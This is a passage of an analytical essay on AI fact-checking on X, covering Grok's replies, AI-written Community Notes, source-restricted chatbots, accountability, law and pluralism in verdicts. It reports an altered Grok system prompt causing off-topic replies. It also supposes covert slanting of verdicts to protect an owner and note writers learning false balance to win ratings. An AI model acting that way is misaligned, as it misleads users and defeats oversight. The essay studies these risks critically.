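People noticed the South African replies because they were so far off topic. Suppose a subtler instruction raised Grok's error rate on one topic from 10% to 13%. Testers would need about 1,800 answers from before the change and 1,800 from after it, all on claims with known verdicts, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to have started testing before anyone suspected a problem.

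Community Notes is harder for an owner to influence. Indicator reported that Musk has accused the programme of being "gamed by governments & legacy media", but notes still need approval from raters who usually disagree with each other. Anyone can download the notes and ratings, and X has released the Community Writer's code, including its prompts. Outsiders can therefore see the instructions X gives the models, though not everything the models learned in training.

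The owner's posts create a further conflict of interest. DiResta writes that Musk frequently amplifies election conspiracy theories and that he helped to spread the Los Angeles vote rumour. AI writers proposed corrections to that rumour, but the raters failed to agree on them. Still, a company that writes most of the visible corrections could choose not to draft one about its owner, and outsiders could not easily tell that choice from an ordinary failure to find sources.

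### Would anyone notice?

The last claim is that people who defer to AI lose the means to catch mistakes. The direct evidence for this is limited. People's unaided judgment got worse in the month-long study by Rani and colleagues, but the study had no comparison group. *Epistemological Fault Lines* argues more modestly that AI leaves evaluation to the user while making it easier to skip.

Most people have never been able to check a doctor's or an accountant's work either, and they rely on others to notice when things go wrong. Goldman compares the layperson to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. Readers can likewise learn from DFRLab or Full Fact that a chatbot is bad at identifying videos. This only works if enough people keep the skills to test how accurate chatbots are.

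A wrong verdict with a large audience is likely to be challenged even if few readers check it. If each person who sees it has a 1% chance of checking it and speaking up, a verdict with 1,000 readers will almost certainly be challenged. If that chance drops to 0.1%, the probability of a challenge falls to 63%, and at 0.01% it is under 10%. The median Grok answer in Bobek's sample had 44 views. At 1% per reader, there would be only a 36% chance that anyone would challenge a mistake in it. A small audience limits the harm of each wrong answer but also makes it more likely to go unchallenged.

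Community Notes has been one of the largest groups of human fact-checkers, and it may be shrinking because of AI. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that participation fell after Grok launched on X. According to Indicator's account of their paper, they used data from the three months before the launch to project participation without Grok, and the declines were statistically significant.

Three months is a short period to base a projection on, and anything else that changed in March 2025 could look like an effect of Grok. Volunteers were also already leaving. Of the people who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024. The study that Indicator described suggests one reason. It compared people whose first note scored just above or just below the 0.40 threshold, and found that having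 the note shown made them 5% more likely to write another. Meanwhile, the share of notes that X showed fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025.

Bobek and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Zhou and Hou. They found that Grok's involvement with a post did not predict later activity on Community Notes, and they see the two systems as complementary. In Wack and Warren's sample, too, Community Notes contributors often responded quickly to doubtful posts without help from Grok. For 45.5% of the questioned posts that had a note, the first note came before the first question to Grok.

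The two conclusions are compatible, because Grok could draw volunteers away from the programme without changing which posts the remaining volunteers choose. Zhou and Hou's result is a reason to take the worry seriously, but the earlier decline makes it hard to say how much of the loss Grok caused.

### Authority moves to whoever picks the sources

One response to unreliable chatbots is to restrict the sources they can use. NewsGuard, which has tested other companies' chatbots for years, now sells one that works this way. *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbot may use only about 12,000 websites that NewsGuard's journalists consider generally reliable, including newspapers, universities, hospitals and government sites. The journalists have rated more than 36,000 websites on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects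 its errors and separates news from opinion. The chatbot cites its sources in each answer.

This should protect the chatbot against planted stories, because a propagandist would first have to get a website past NewsGuard's reviewers. But it transfers much of the authority from the model to the people who keep the list, so users still depend on someone else's judgment. If the reviewers wrongly exclude a site that was first with a true story, no user will get that story until an approved site repeats it. And if an approved site makes a mistake, its place on the list gives the mistake extra credibility.

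Every AI checker has some version of this list. A search engine's ranking also determines which pages a model reads, usually by rules that users can't inspect. DiResta's election bot often relies on journalists because official sites block it, so the journalists' choice of stories limits what it can correct. NewsGuard at least names its criteria, and a critic can dispute a particular site's rating.

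NewsGuard rates publishers, but it also pays some of them and competes with the AI companies whose products it tests. It shares revenue with participating publishers when its chatbot cites them, and European partners keep half of the subscription income from readers they bring in. These commercial interests don't show that its ratings are unfair, but somebody with no stake in the chatbot should check a sample of the sites it excludes and ask it the same questions that NewsGuard asks rival products.

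## Accountability for wrong verdicts

Outsiders who find a fact-checker's mistake often cannot force a correction. Doing so requires accountability, which depends on who answers for a verdict, to whom, by what standard, and with what consequence if the verdict was wrong. For example, a newspaper that libels a builder answers to the builder in court, by the standard of defamation law, and may have to pay damages.

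Transparency helps people find wrong verdicts but doesn't impose consequences for them. X publishes notes, ratings and the Community Writer's code, so anyone can look for mistakes and write about them, but X can ignore what they write. Transparency still matters because people need to see a mistake before they can demand that it be corrected.

### What followed the Boston error

The account that drafted the false note about Boston Common used a pseudonym that X had generated at random, so readers couldn't tell from the name who ran it. The account was accountable to the raters, who judge whether notes are helpful, and they never approved this one. A screenshot of the note spread the false claim anyway, while the note was still collecting ratings. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard told Columbia Journalism Review that this was the first time she could remember that happening.

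Reporters at Lead Stories, the BBC and PolitiFact made the corrections, but they had no power over the note writer or Grok. A month later, the account was the most prolific contributor to Community Notes, with 1,143 notes since 1 September, according to *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025). One false draft would be a poor reason to ban an account, and many of its other notes may have been useful. But under the rules that Miller and colleagues describe, X never counts an undecided draft like this one as an error when it sets a writer's daily limit. At worst, the draft counts as a note that X did not show.

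X has also been slow to describe itself as an author. In an older copy of its guide to the programme, X says that it "doesn't write, rate or moderate notes" unless they break its rules. That was fair when volunteers wrote all the notes. X's own accounts now write more than half of the notes shown, so X is as responsible for those notes as any author would be, even though raters still decide which notes appear.

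### How X compares with professional fact-checkers

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute in the United States, certifies organisations that follow its code of principles. Its rules offer a useful comparison:

| Mechanism | Community Notes | Grok's replies on X | IFCN-certified fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and sources | At least one link | Often no source | All significant evidence |
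| AI label | On the rating form and the note's details page | The account is openly an AI | No mention in the code |
| Public log | Notes and ratings to download | Public posts that outsiders have to collect | Published articles and methods |
| Appeal | The post's author can request another review | Users can argue in replies | Complaint to the publisher |
| Notice to people who saw the error | Messages about posts that receive a note | A new answer if somebody asks again | Publishers must try to reach the original readers |
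| Independent audit | Anyone can analyse the data | Researchers can test samples | Regular review by an outside assessor |
| Loss of the right to publish | Lower limits for AI writers with poor ratings | At the owner's discretion | Suspension or loss of certification |

Professional fact-checkers have to give much fuller reasons. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires them to identify their evidence well enough for readers to repeat the work, use more than one named source for key points where possible, and present evidence on both sides. A Community Note has to fit into 280 characters, which leaves little room for contrary evidence. Even a single link helps, though, because readers can open it and check whether it supports the note.

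A label tells readers that an AI wrote a note, but not which person or company is responsible for it. BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* reported that X promised to mark AI writers' notes clearly when it announced them. The code that X released for the Community Writer lists the accounts it has used, so a determined reader can now identify them. Some operators voluntarily disclose more. DiResta writes about her election bot under her own name. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* publishes every step that another political note writer takes, including how many posts it has seen and how many notes it has drafted.

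### Appeals and corrections

Contestability is an affected person's ability to challenge a verdict and have it reconsidered. To do so, the person has to know about the verdict and its basis, and be able to reach somebody who can change it. The users who challenged Grok's answer about the Tehran fire could only argue with the software that had made the mistake.

X says its staff cannot edit a Community Note, though anyone can report one that breaks the site's rules. If a post's author requests another review, a group of contributors reassesses the note and may leave its rating unchanged, according to *What are Community Notes on Twitter?* by the marketing company Metricool. Contributors therefore judge the note's helpfulness again, which may work well for a note that few people had rated but is less promising for a false note that both political camps believe.

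Professional fact-checking offers limited means of appealing a verdict. Complaints about an article go to its publisher, and the *Complaints Policy* of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) states that the network "is not an appeals body". IFCN considers only whether an organisation has violated its code. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) accepts complaints from people dissatisfied with the publisher's answer, but it won't examine a single article unless the breach is significant. In both systems, a careful organisation can reach a wrong verdict, refuse to change it and keep its certification.

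Appeals also miss errors that benefit the person who posted the claim. Suppose a checker calls 50 true posts false and 50 false posts true. People whose true posts were called false have a reason to appeal, but the others benefit from the mistake. Even if appeals corrected the verdicts on all 50 true posts, half of the errors would remain.

Missing notes create the same problem. In October 2026, NewsGuard found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the American midterm elections, including some that Musk had promoted, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). People who post false claims wouldn't appeal when no correction appears, and other users can propose notes but can't make X or its raters explain why none appeared.

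A correction still has to reach the people who believed the error. Musk announced in July 2026 that X would send direct messages to people who had liked, replied to or reposted a post that later received a note (Mitchell, 2026, *X Will DM You When Posts You Engaged With Get Fact-Checked*). Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, thought the plan seemed to repeat an existing procedure. The plan would not have helped in Boston, where raters never approved the false note.

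Grok's errors should be easier to follow up, because X knows who asked. When the Community Note appeared on the fake airport video, for example, X could have had Grok send a correction to everyone it had told the damage was real. People who only read those answers would be harder to reach, but X could attach the correction to the answers themselves.

### What outsiders can audit

Two public trackers run by Indicator show how much outsiders can learn from X's data. One of them, the *AI Community Notes tracker*, follows the share of notes written by AI or by AI and people together, using X's files, which identify accounts that came in through the AI interface and mark Collaborative Notes. The AI share was about 23% in February 2026 and peaked at almost 59% on 5 May.

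The tracker counts notes that raters found helpful, so it cannot show how many are true. It also could not identify who ran the AI accounts. X releases note statuses after a 48-hour delay, and Indicator warns that the releases sometimes pause without explanation. About 5% of the notes listed as helpful are missing from the files containing the notes themselves, perhaps because their authors or X removed them. Still, Community Notes is much easier to audit than the versions at Meta and TikTok, which copied the idea without the open data.

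The other tracker covers Grok. Each day it finds the English-language post that drew the most fact-checking replies from Grok within 24 hours, and shows the number of requests, a typical reply and any Community Notes. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that the tracker confirmed that Grok still relied on sources Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters. The tracker also helped to expose a case in which someone had subverted the rating of notes.

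A program uses the wording of Grok's replies to classify each verdict as true, false or mixed, and the tracker reports the majority verdict without checking whether it is right. Indicator uses the middle reply in time order as the typical one, to avoid hasty early answers. This is sensible for showing where Grok ended up, but it can hide the errors that most need correcting. If Grok misled the first 100 people who asked and gave the next 200 the right answer, the tracker would show the right answer.

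An auditor can find out whether verdicts are true only by checking a random sample against evidence, and none of these systems requires that. Even the 31 criteria that IFCN's assessors apply mostly concern methods, funding and openness. According to IFCN, applicants can appeal to its board if an assessor has ignored or misrepresented their evidence. Most certified organisations have to renew every year. This process checks how organisations work, but one could pass it and still get many facts wrong.

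IFCN has graduated penalties. For a minor breach it talks to the organisation privately, and for a more serious one it publishes a statement with the agreed remedy. It can then suspend or withdraw certification, and an organisation that loses it can't reapply for two years. The organisation may keep publishing, but Meta has required certification from the fact-checkers it pays, so the loss could be expensive. That threat weakened in the United States when Meta ended its programme there. No outside body like IFCN can suspend Grok's right to answer, which leaves accountability to the courts and regulators.

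### What the law requires

European law mainly regulates how platforms operate, not the accuracy of each statement on them. The Digital Services Act puts special duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union, including X. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create for elections and public debate, pay for yearly independent audits, and give qualified researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

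A platform that removes a post or restricts its visibility must also give the author reasons and a way to complain. The author can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform. A Community Note adds text and leaves the post up, so someone whose true post gets a false note probably can't use this route.

The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly to examine whether Community Notes was effective against manipulation. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' data access. The finding on data access matters for auditing, but the fine was not for any wrong verdict.

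Defamation law deals with individual statements. In a Georgia case, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because ChatGPT had warned that it could make mistakes, the journalist had not believed the story, and Walters had not proved negligence or recoverable harm. Grok's replies on X are harder for its developer to defend because strangers can read and may believe them. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued a preliminary order against xAI after Grok falsely stated that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money.

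These suits give some people a remedy that no fact-checking code offers, but only if the error damages somebody's reputation, so nobody could sue for defamation over the wrong location of a fire. MSNBC might have argued that a false charge of faking footage damaged its reputation, but under American law it would probably have had to prove that the publisher knew the charge was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. It is unclear how a court would apply that test to a chatbot.

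The US government has also used its spending power. President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids slanting answers towards dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. If a supplier breaks these terms and the agency ends the contract, the supplier may have to pay for the system's removal. The order covers only government purchases, so it doesn't govern Grok's answers on X, though a company may prefer to adjust one model for all its customers.

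### When the state becomes the arbiter

A state that punishes false statements by AI has to decide which statements are false, including statements about itself. The July 2025 order shows why this worries people. Few would object to its principles of truthfulness and neutrality, but its only named example of dogma comes from the president's opponents. A later president could replace that example without changing the rest of the wording.

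Officials who correct the government's supporters may also lose their jobs. During the 2020 election, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, then under Chris Krebs, ran a website called Rumor Control that quickly answered viral claims about the vote. DiResta considers the site highly useful and says Trump fired Krebs and had him investigated because of this work.

This objection applies much more strongly to an official list of truths than to duties to keep records, answer complaints and notify people of corrections. A regulator can check whether X replied to an appeal without deciding who was right. Libel courts do decide what is true, but only one statement at a time and after hearing both sides. Even procedural rules can give officials leverage, especially vague ones such as the duty to reduce risks to public debate.

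### Proposals for judging AI truthfulness

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Many laws against lying require either an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for an AI, or proof of harm, which is difficult to trace. This standard requires neither. It also does not depend on whether a system believes what it says, because a rule against insincerity would reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods.

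The standard would rise as the technology improved. In October 2025, a developer might have argued that a note writer could not reliably tell one Boston crowd from another. By June 2026, X's Community Writer was checking for mismatched footage, so the same mistake would be much harder to excuse. Breaking news would be judged differently because the facts may not be known yet. Mantzarlis notes that Grok confidently spread misinformation about the Bondi Beach attack and American strikes on Iran. If nobody yet knew the facts, the negligence would be in stating the claims so confidently.

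Evans and colleagues describe two kinds of institution that could apply the standard. A certifier would test a system before release, and an adjudicator would rule on statements that people challenged afterwards. Certification works only if the released system stays the same as the one tested, and Grok's altered system prompt in May 2025 shows how easily that can fail. Adjudication needs a record of each statement and its context. Other organisations could try to provoke falsehoods from systems already in use and publish the results. NewsGuard and Full Fact already do something similar, but they have no adjudicator to take their findings to.

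Penalties would have to cost a company more, on average, than it saves by checking carelessly. If a company saves $10 in checking costs for every false statement it lets through, and the adjudicator catches one in a thousand, the fine for each one caught would have to exceed $10,000. Fines could be smaller if the adjudicator caught more false statements, which is another reason to keep records that outsiders can search.

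The proposal could also make the remaining errors more dangerous, since people who trust a certified system may act on its answers without checking them. Evans and colleagues accept this risk but expect less harm overall, and they recommend extra safeguards for high-stakes decisions.

Evans and colleagues compare the worst outcome of capture to the "Ministry of Truth" in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government or company could appoint friendly judges, and later rulings could repeat those judges' errors by treating them as precedent. Evans and colleagues would therefore base rulings more on evidence than on precedent, and let AI systems state almost any opinion with a suitable caveat. A system could say, for instance, that the adjudicator would probably consider a claim false but that the evidence deserves another look. This protects dissent, although the caveat might make a true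 but unpopular claim much less persuasive.

They also suggest having several bodies, though they recognise that this creates more targets. Whether it helps depends on how the bodies share power. Suppose each of three bodies has a 10% chance of capture, independently of the others. There is a 27% chance that at least one is captured, but only a 2.8% chance that two or more are. Three bodies are therefore more dangerous than one if any of them can punish a developer alone. They are much safer than one if two have to agree, unless the same government appoints all three.

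A decentralised body, such as Wikipedia's community of editors, might be harder to capture. Community Notes comes close to this model, but making a system hard to capture can mean that errors go uncorrected, as with the rumour about the Los Angeles vote.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, later proposed dealing with capture country by country. It developed factors to guide the expansion of community notes beyond the United States, including safeguards for countries with repressive governments. It is sensible to check whether raters can disagree freely before relying on their agreement. But Meta set up the Board and does not have to follow its policy advice, so the Board cannot penalize the company for ignoring these safeguards.

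## Pluralism among fact-checkers and verdicts

Splitting authority among several bodies protects against capture only if the bodies are truly separate, and the same goes for fact-checkers. A fact-checking system can be pluralistic in four ways:

- many writers, who draft verdicts independently of each other
- many judges, who decide which drafts the public sees
- many sources of evidence
- several defensible answers within one verdict

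A system can have one kind of pluralism and lack the others. Community Notes has a large and varied crowd of raters, but fewer independent writers than accounts writing notes. Eight bots wrote half of the visible notes in May 2026, and most of them run on Grok, according to Mahadevan's *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers*. Grok also drafts Collaborative Notes. If Grok's interpretation of a post is wrong, several accounts may propose notes with the same mistake. Raters can reject those notes, but they may have no better one to approve.

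A note can also have fewer independent sources than links. In R Street's data, AI notes averaged 2.2 links and human notes 1.4, but a second link adds little if both pages repeat one Reuters story. MediaPost's *AI Chatbots To Begin Writing 'Community Notes' On X* describes a Bloomberg analysis of 1.1 million notes, in which the 40 most-cited websites accounted for half of the notes.

Conversely, a single chatbot can give several answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to present several perspectives. Because they all come from one model, no other source supplies a view that it leaves out.

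### What it takes to add a writer

According to Miller and colleagues, before an outside AI writer can start writing trial notes, its developer must accept X's terms and use an account that has a verified email address and phone number and is not already a contributor.

Adding an independent AI note writer can take money and outside help, as nathanpmyoung's account of building an early one shows. The program used paid models from Perplexity and Anthropic, so it did not depend on Grok. The project had a lead developer, help from two members of X's Community Notes team, and money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Foundation. The developer doubts the work would have happened without that funding. People saw the program's notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks, but X limited how often the program could post because it had not yet written many good notes.

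Mahadevan's own bot covers only American politics and uses Anthropic's Claude. In a test on 332 political posts, it wrote six notes, at about $4.40 each. At that rate, it would have to examine about 2,800 posts to produce the 50 trial notes that X requires. Raters had approved a note on all 332 posts, so the cautious bot missed nearly all the posts that needed one. Mahadevan estimates that bots using only Grok cost two to five cents per published note. Unlike other models, Grok can also read the whole discussion under a post.

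Other models can still write reasonable notes. When Mahadevan gave nine models the same evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.29 points out of 5 below the more expensive Claude Opus 4.7 on the 17 posts that both wrote about. The ranking is rough because Opus was also the judge and was predicting what raters would think. But the test suggests that Grok's advantage comes more from cost and access than from any special skill at writing notes.

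Mahadevan trained a cheap, small open model on 3,237 successful notes, and it did much worse. It learned the notes' style but did not learn to base its claims on evidence, and it scored 1 out of 5 for factual accuracy even when given search results.

### Three ways for one model to represent many views

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms of pluralism for a single model:

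- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as a culture or a school of thought.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of the population would answer yes, so does the model, 60% of the time.

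Take the claim "immigration lowers wages". It does not say which country, which workers or how many years it covers. Once somebody fills in those details, the claim still mixes matters of record with estimates and values, and the three forms treat each differently:

| Part of the dispute | Presenting the range | Steering to a perspective | Matching a population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled: how many immigrants arrived, and what happened to recorded wages | One answer | The same answer from every perspective | Repeats popular mistakes |
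| Disputed: what wages would have been without immigration | The main estimates and why they differ | Explains which estimates each side relies on | Reports the public's guesses |
| Values: whether gains to some people justify losses to others | The main positions | Argues from the chosen position | Shows how common each position is |

Presenting the range is most useful for the disputed estimates. Economists can compare places with many and few immigrants, or groups of workers who face more and less competition from immigrants. The choice can change the result, so readers need to know which comparison produced each estimate. Steering is more useful for values, since a reader may want to know how a trade unionist and an employer would each weigh the same losses and gains.

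Matching the spread of answers in a population is useful for researchers who want to try out a survey before paying to run it on people, but it makes no sense for verdicts. A chatbot that matched a divided public would tell some users a claim was true and others it was false, more or less at random. Somebody would also have to decide which country's public it should match.

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer "reasonable" if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Popular support is a fair test for opinions about who should bear the costs of immigration. If applied to facts, it could make the Los Angeles vote rumour a reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues intend Overton pluralism for questions without a single correct answer, which would exclude questions about a completed vote count. But they also call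 an answer "correct" if agreement with it is overwhelming, and a large majority can be wrong. For factual questions, a checker should use only the parts of the definitions of "reasonable" and "correct" that concern evidence.

### Combining several notes into one

Another approach merges different people's contributions. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that combines proposed Community Notes into one that people with different views should find helpful. For each post, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini writes 100 drafts from various selections of the existing notes. A second model, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, predicts how a random jury of raters would judge each draft. The program scores the drafts by applying the Community Notes algorithm to these predictions. It also rejects drafts that express opinions or add links that weren't in the original notes.

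In one example, a post reported that President Biden had promised to cancel medical debt for millions of people if re-elected. One note cited a Supreme Court ruling on student loans as evidence that he had no power to do so. Another mentioned his administration's plan to keep medical debt out of credit reports. The Supernote included both points and left out a third note's prediction that "He's not going to do it".

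De and colleagues tested the program with 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, on 100 posts. Without knowing which note was which, people preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. In a smaller test, they preferred it to a random draft from the same program 61.5% of the time, so the simulated jury helped pick better drafts.

But the Supernotes' average score on the Community Notes algorithm was only 0.32, above the 0.24 for existing notes but below the 0.40 needed for X to show a note. The program had predicted that every Supernote in the test would pass. Part of the shortfall may come from the small number of ratings, about five per note. Choosing the highest of 100 predictions also tends to favour drafts that the model has overrated.

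The simulated jury is also less pluralistic than its size suggests, because one model predicts the opinions of all its imaginary raters, who can number in the hundreds. A mistake in that model can affect every vote. R Street has proposed using AI raters with different political perspectives to help sort notes on X. These raters could have the same weakness if they shared a model. R Street would give their ratings less weight than human ones, label them and check them regularly for bias.

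Merging notes doesn't make them true either. The Supernote about medical debt kept the claim that Biden lacked the power to cancel it, but cited a ruling about student loans. Lawyers could disagree about whether the ruling's reasoning also covers medical debt, but the note gave only one answer. The program doesn't read the linked pages, so it can't check whether they support the notes it combines.

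### Statements that a divided group can accept

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine combines opinions instead of fact-checks. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people can reach agreement through free and rational discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. It works as follows:

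1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the best ones.
4. The people rank these statements and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the group votes again.

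People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. Discussion through the machine also led more people in a group to take the same side of an issue. The gap between the shares on each side grew by about eight percentage points on average. Groups that only read each other's opinions showed no such change.

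The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements. This rose to 36% after the round of criticism.

A minority's influence depends partly on how the system counts votes. Suppose four people would score statement A at 9 out of 10 and a fifth would score it at 1, while all five would score statement B at 6. Statement A has the higher total, but statement B is better for the least satisfied person. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, so A would win by four votes to one. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that designers could change the counting method to give minorities more influence. The choice of method is political, and participants should know about it before they start.

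Some critics object to the goal of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not make consensus the purpose of discussion. The 2024 paper partly anticipates this objection, noting that a group statement can describe several views and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement.

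The machine cannot check facts, which is the more serious limit for fact-checking. Five people who share a mistaken belief about wages could unanimously approve a statement that repeats it. Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%. This shows a change in what people wanted, but it is not evidence of how immigration affects wages. The machine would be more useful for helping people discuss what to do after a fact-checker had established the figures.

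### When several answers mislead

The main objection to giving several answers is false balance, or presenting a settled question as if it were open. If a note on the Los Angeles rumour had said that officials reported votes for Spencer Pratt but others disputed this, both statements would have been true, yet readers would have come away thinking the count was in doubt.

Systems that reward agreement between opposing camps may encourage false balance. A note that gives each camp something to like could get better ratings than a plain correction, and an AI writer trained on those ratings could learn to add a second side where none exists.

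Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, which helps when the numbers are accurate. But they warn that language models are poor at expressing certainty, and Lenz's test suggests that newer models still are.

A better safeguard is to split a claim into parts and decide separately how many answers each part deserves:

| What the checker finds | What it should publish |
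|---|---|
| The evidence rules out all answers but one | One verdict, however many people reject it |
| Sound methods give different estimates | The range, the reasons for it and the support for each estimate |
| The evidence is too thin to support any answer | "Unverifiable", with a list of where it looked |
| The answer depends on values | The competing values, without a verdict |

By this rule, the Los Angeles rumour gets one verdict. The claim that immigration lowers wages gets one verdict on the recorded figures, a range for the effect of immigration, and no verdict on whether the effect is acceptable. The number of people on each side matters only for questions of value. If it also mattered for factual questions, a group with money could get a settled matter treated as open by paying for dissent.

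The instructions that nathanpmyoung wrote for the note writer include a harder case, a post claiming that President Trump had not been seen for several days, amid rumours that he had died. A news report showed that he had been golfing on 29 August 2025. The instructions tell the model to report the golfing but not to call the rumour false, because "His death might be real for all we know."

The rule handles the claim that nobody had seen him, since a recent sighting refutes it. The death rumour is harder because the sighting rules out an earlier death but not one that happened an hour ago. A flat "false" therefore goes slightly beyond the evidence, but giving "alive" and "dead" as two reasonable answers would be absurd.

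The instructions are cautious for a good reason, since the model tended to deny events after seeing only a few search results, but they are too cautious here. For most events, a lack of reports proves little. But every news site would quickly report a president's death, so finding no report after a thorough search is strong evidence that he is alive. A good note would say when he was last seen and that no major news outlet had reported his death, and would call the rumour unsupported. The checker's verdict therefore has to depend on what evidence a search would be expected to find if the claim were true.

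### Choosing a checker that agrees with you

Having many checkers also lets people shop for the verdict they want. Suppose each checker is right about 90% of true-or-false claims and makes its mistakes independently. More checkers make the majority more reliable, but they also make it easier to find one that is wrong:

| Number of checkers | Majority is right | At least one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
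| 1 | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 41.0% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 61.3% |

If five checkers err independently and each has a 10% chance of supporting a false claim, a person who wants support for that claim has a 41% chance of getting it from at least one of them, and can post a screenshot of that answer alone. If all five were copies of one checker, the chance would be only 10%. Independence therefore helps people who compare all the verdicts, but it also helps people who pick the one they want.

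People can end up with a fact-checker that favours their side without being dishonest. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most liberals and conservatives chose the chatbot on their own side, though many would probably have said they were choosing the one they trusted. Personalisation could remove even that choice, because a chatbot that had learned a user's politics might slant its verdicts without being asked. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism, in which the model adapts to one user's values.

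In arbitration, the parties choose an arbitrator before they know the ruling, which limits shopping for a favorable one. Two people arguing on X could likewise agree on a fact-checker before either of them asks it. A platform could also show the verdicts of several fact-checkers together, so that a user who likes one verdict also sees any that disagree.

Developers can also limit what steering can change. A user could choose whether an answer about immigration gives more attention to low-paid workers, employers or migrants, but the wage figures and the range of estimates would stay the same. Outsiders could test this by asking about the same claims under opposing settings and comparing only the factual parts of the answers.
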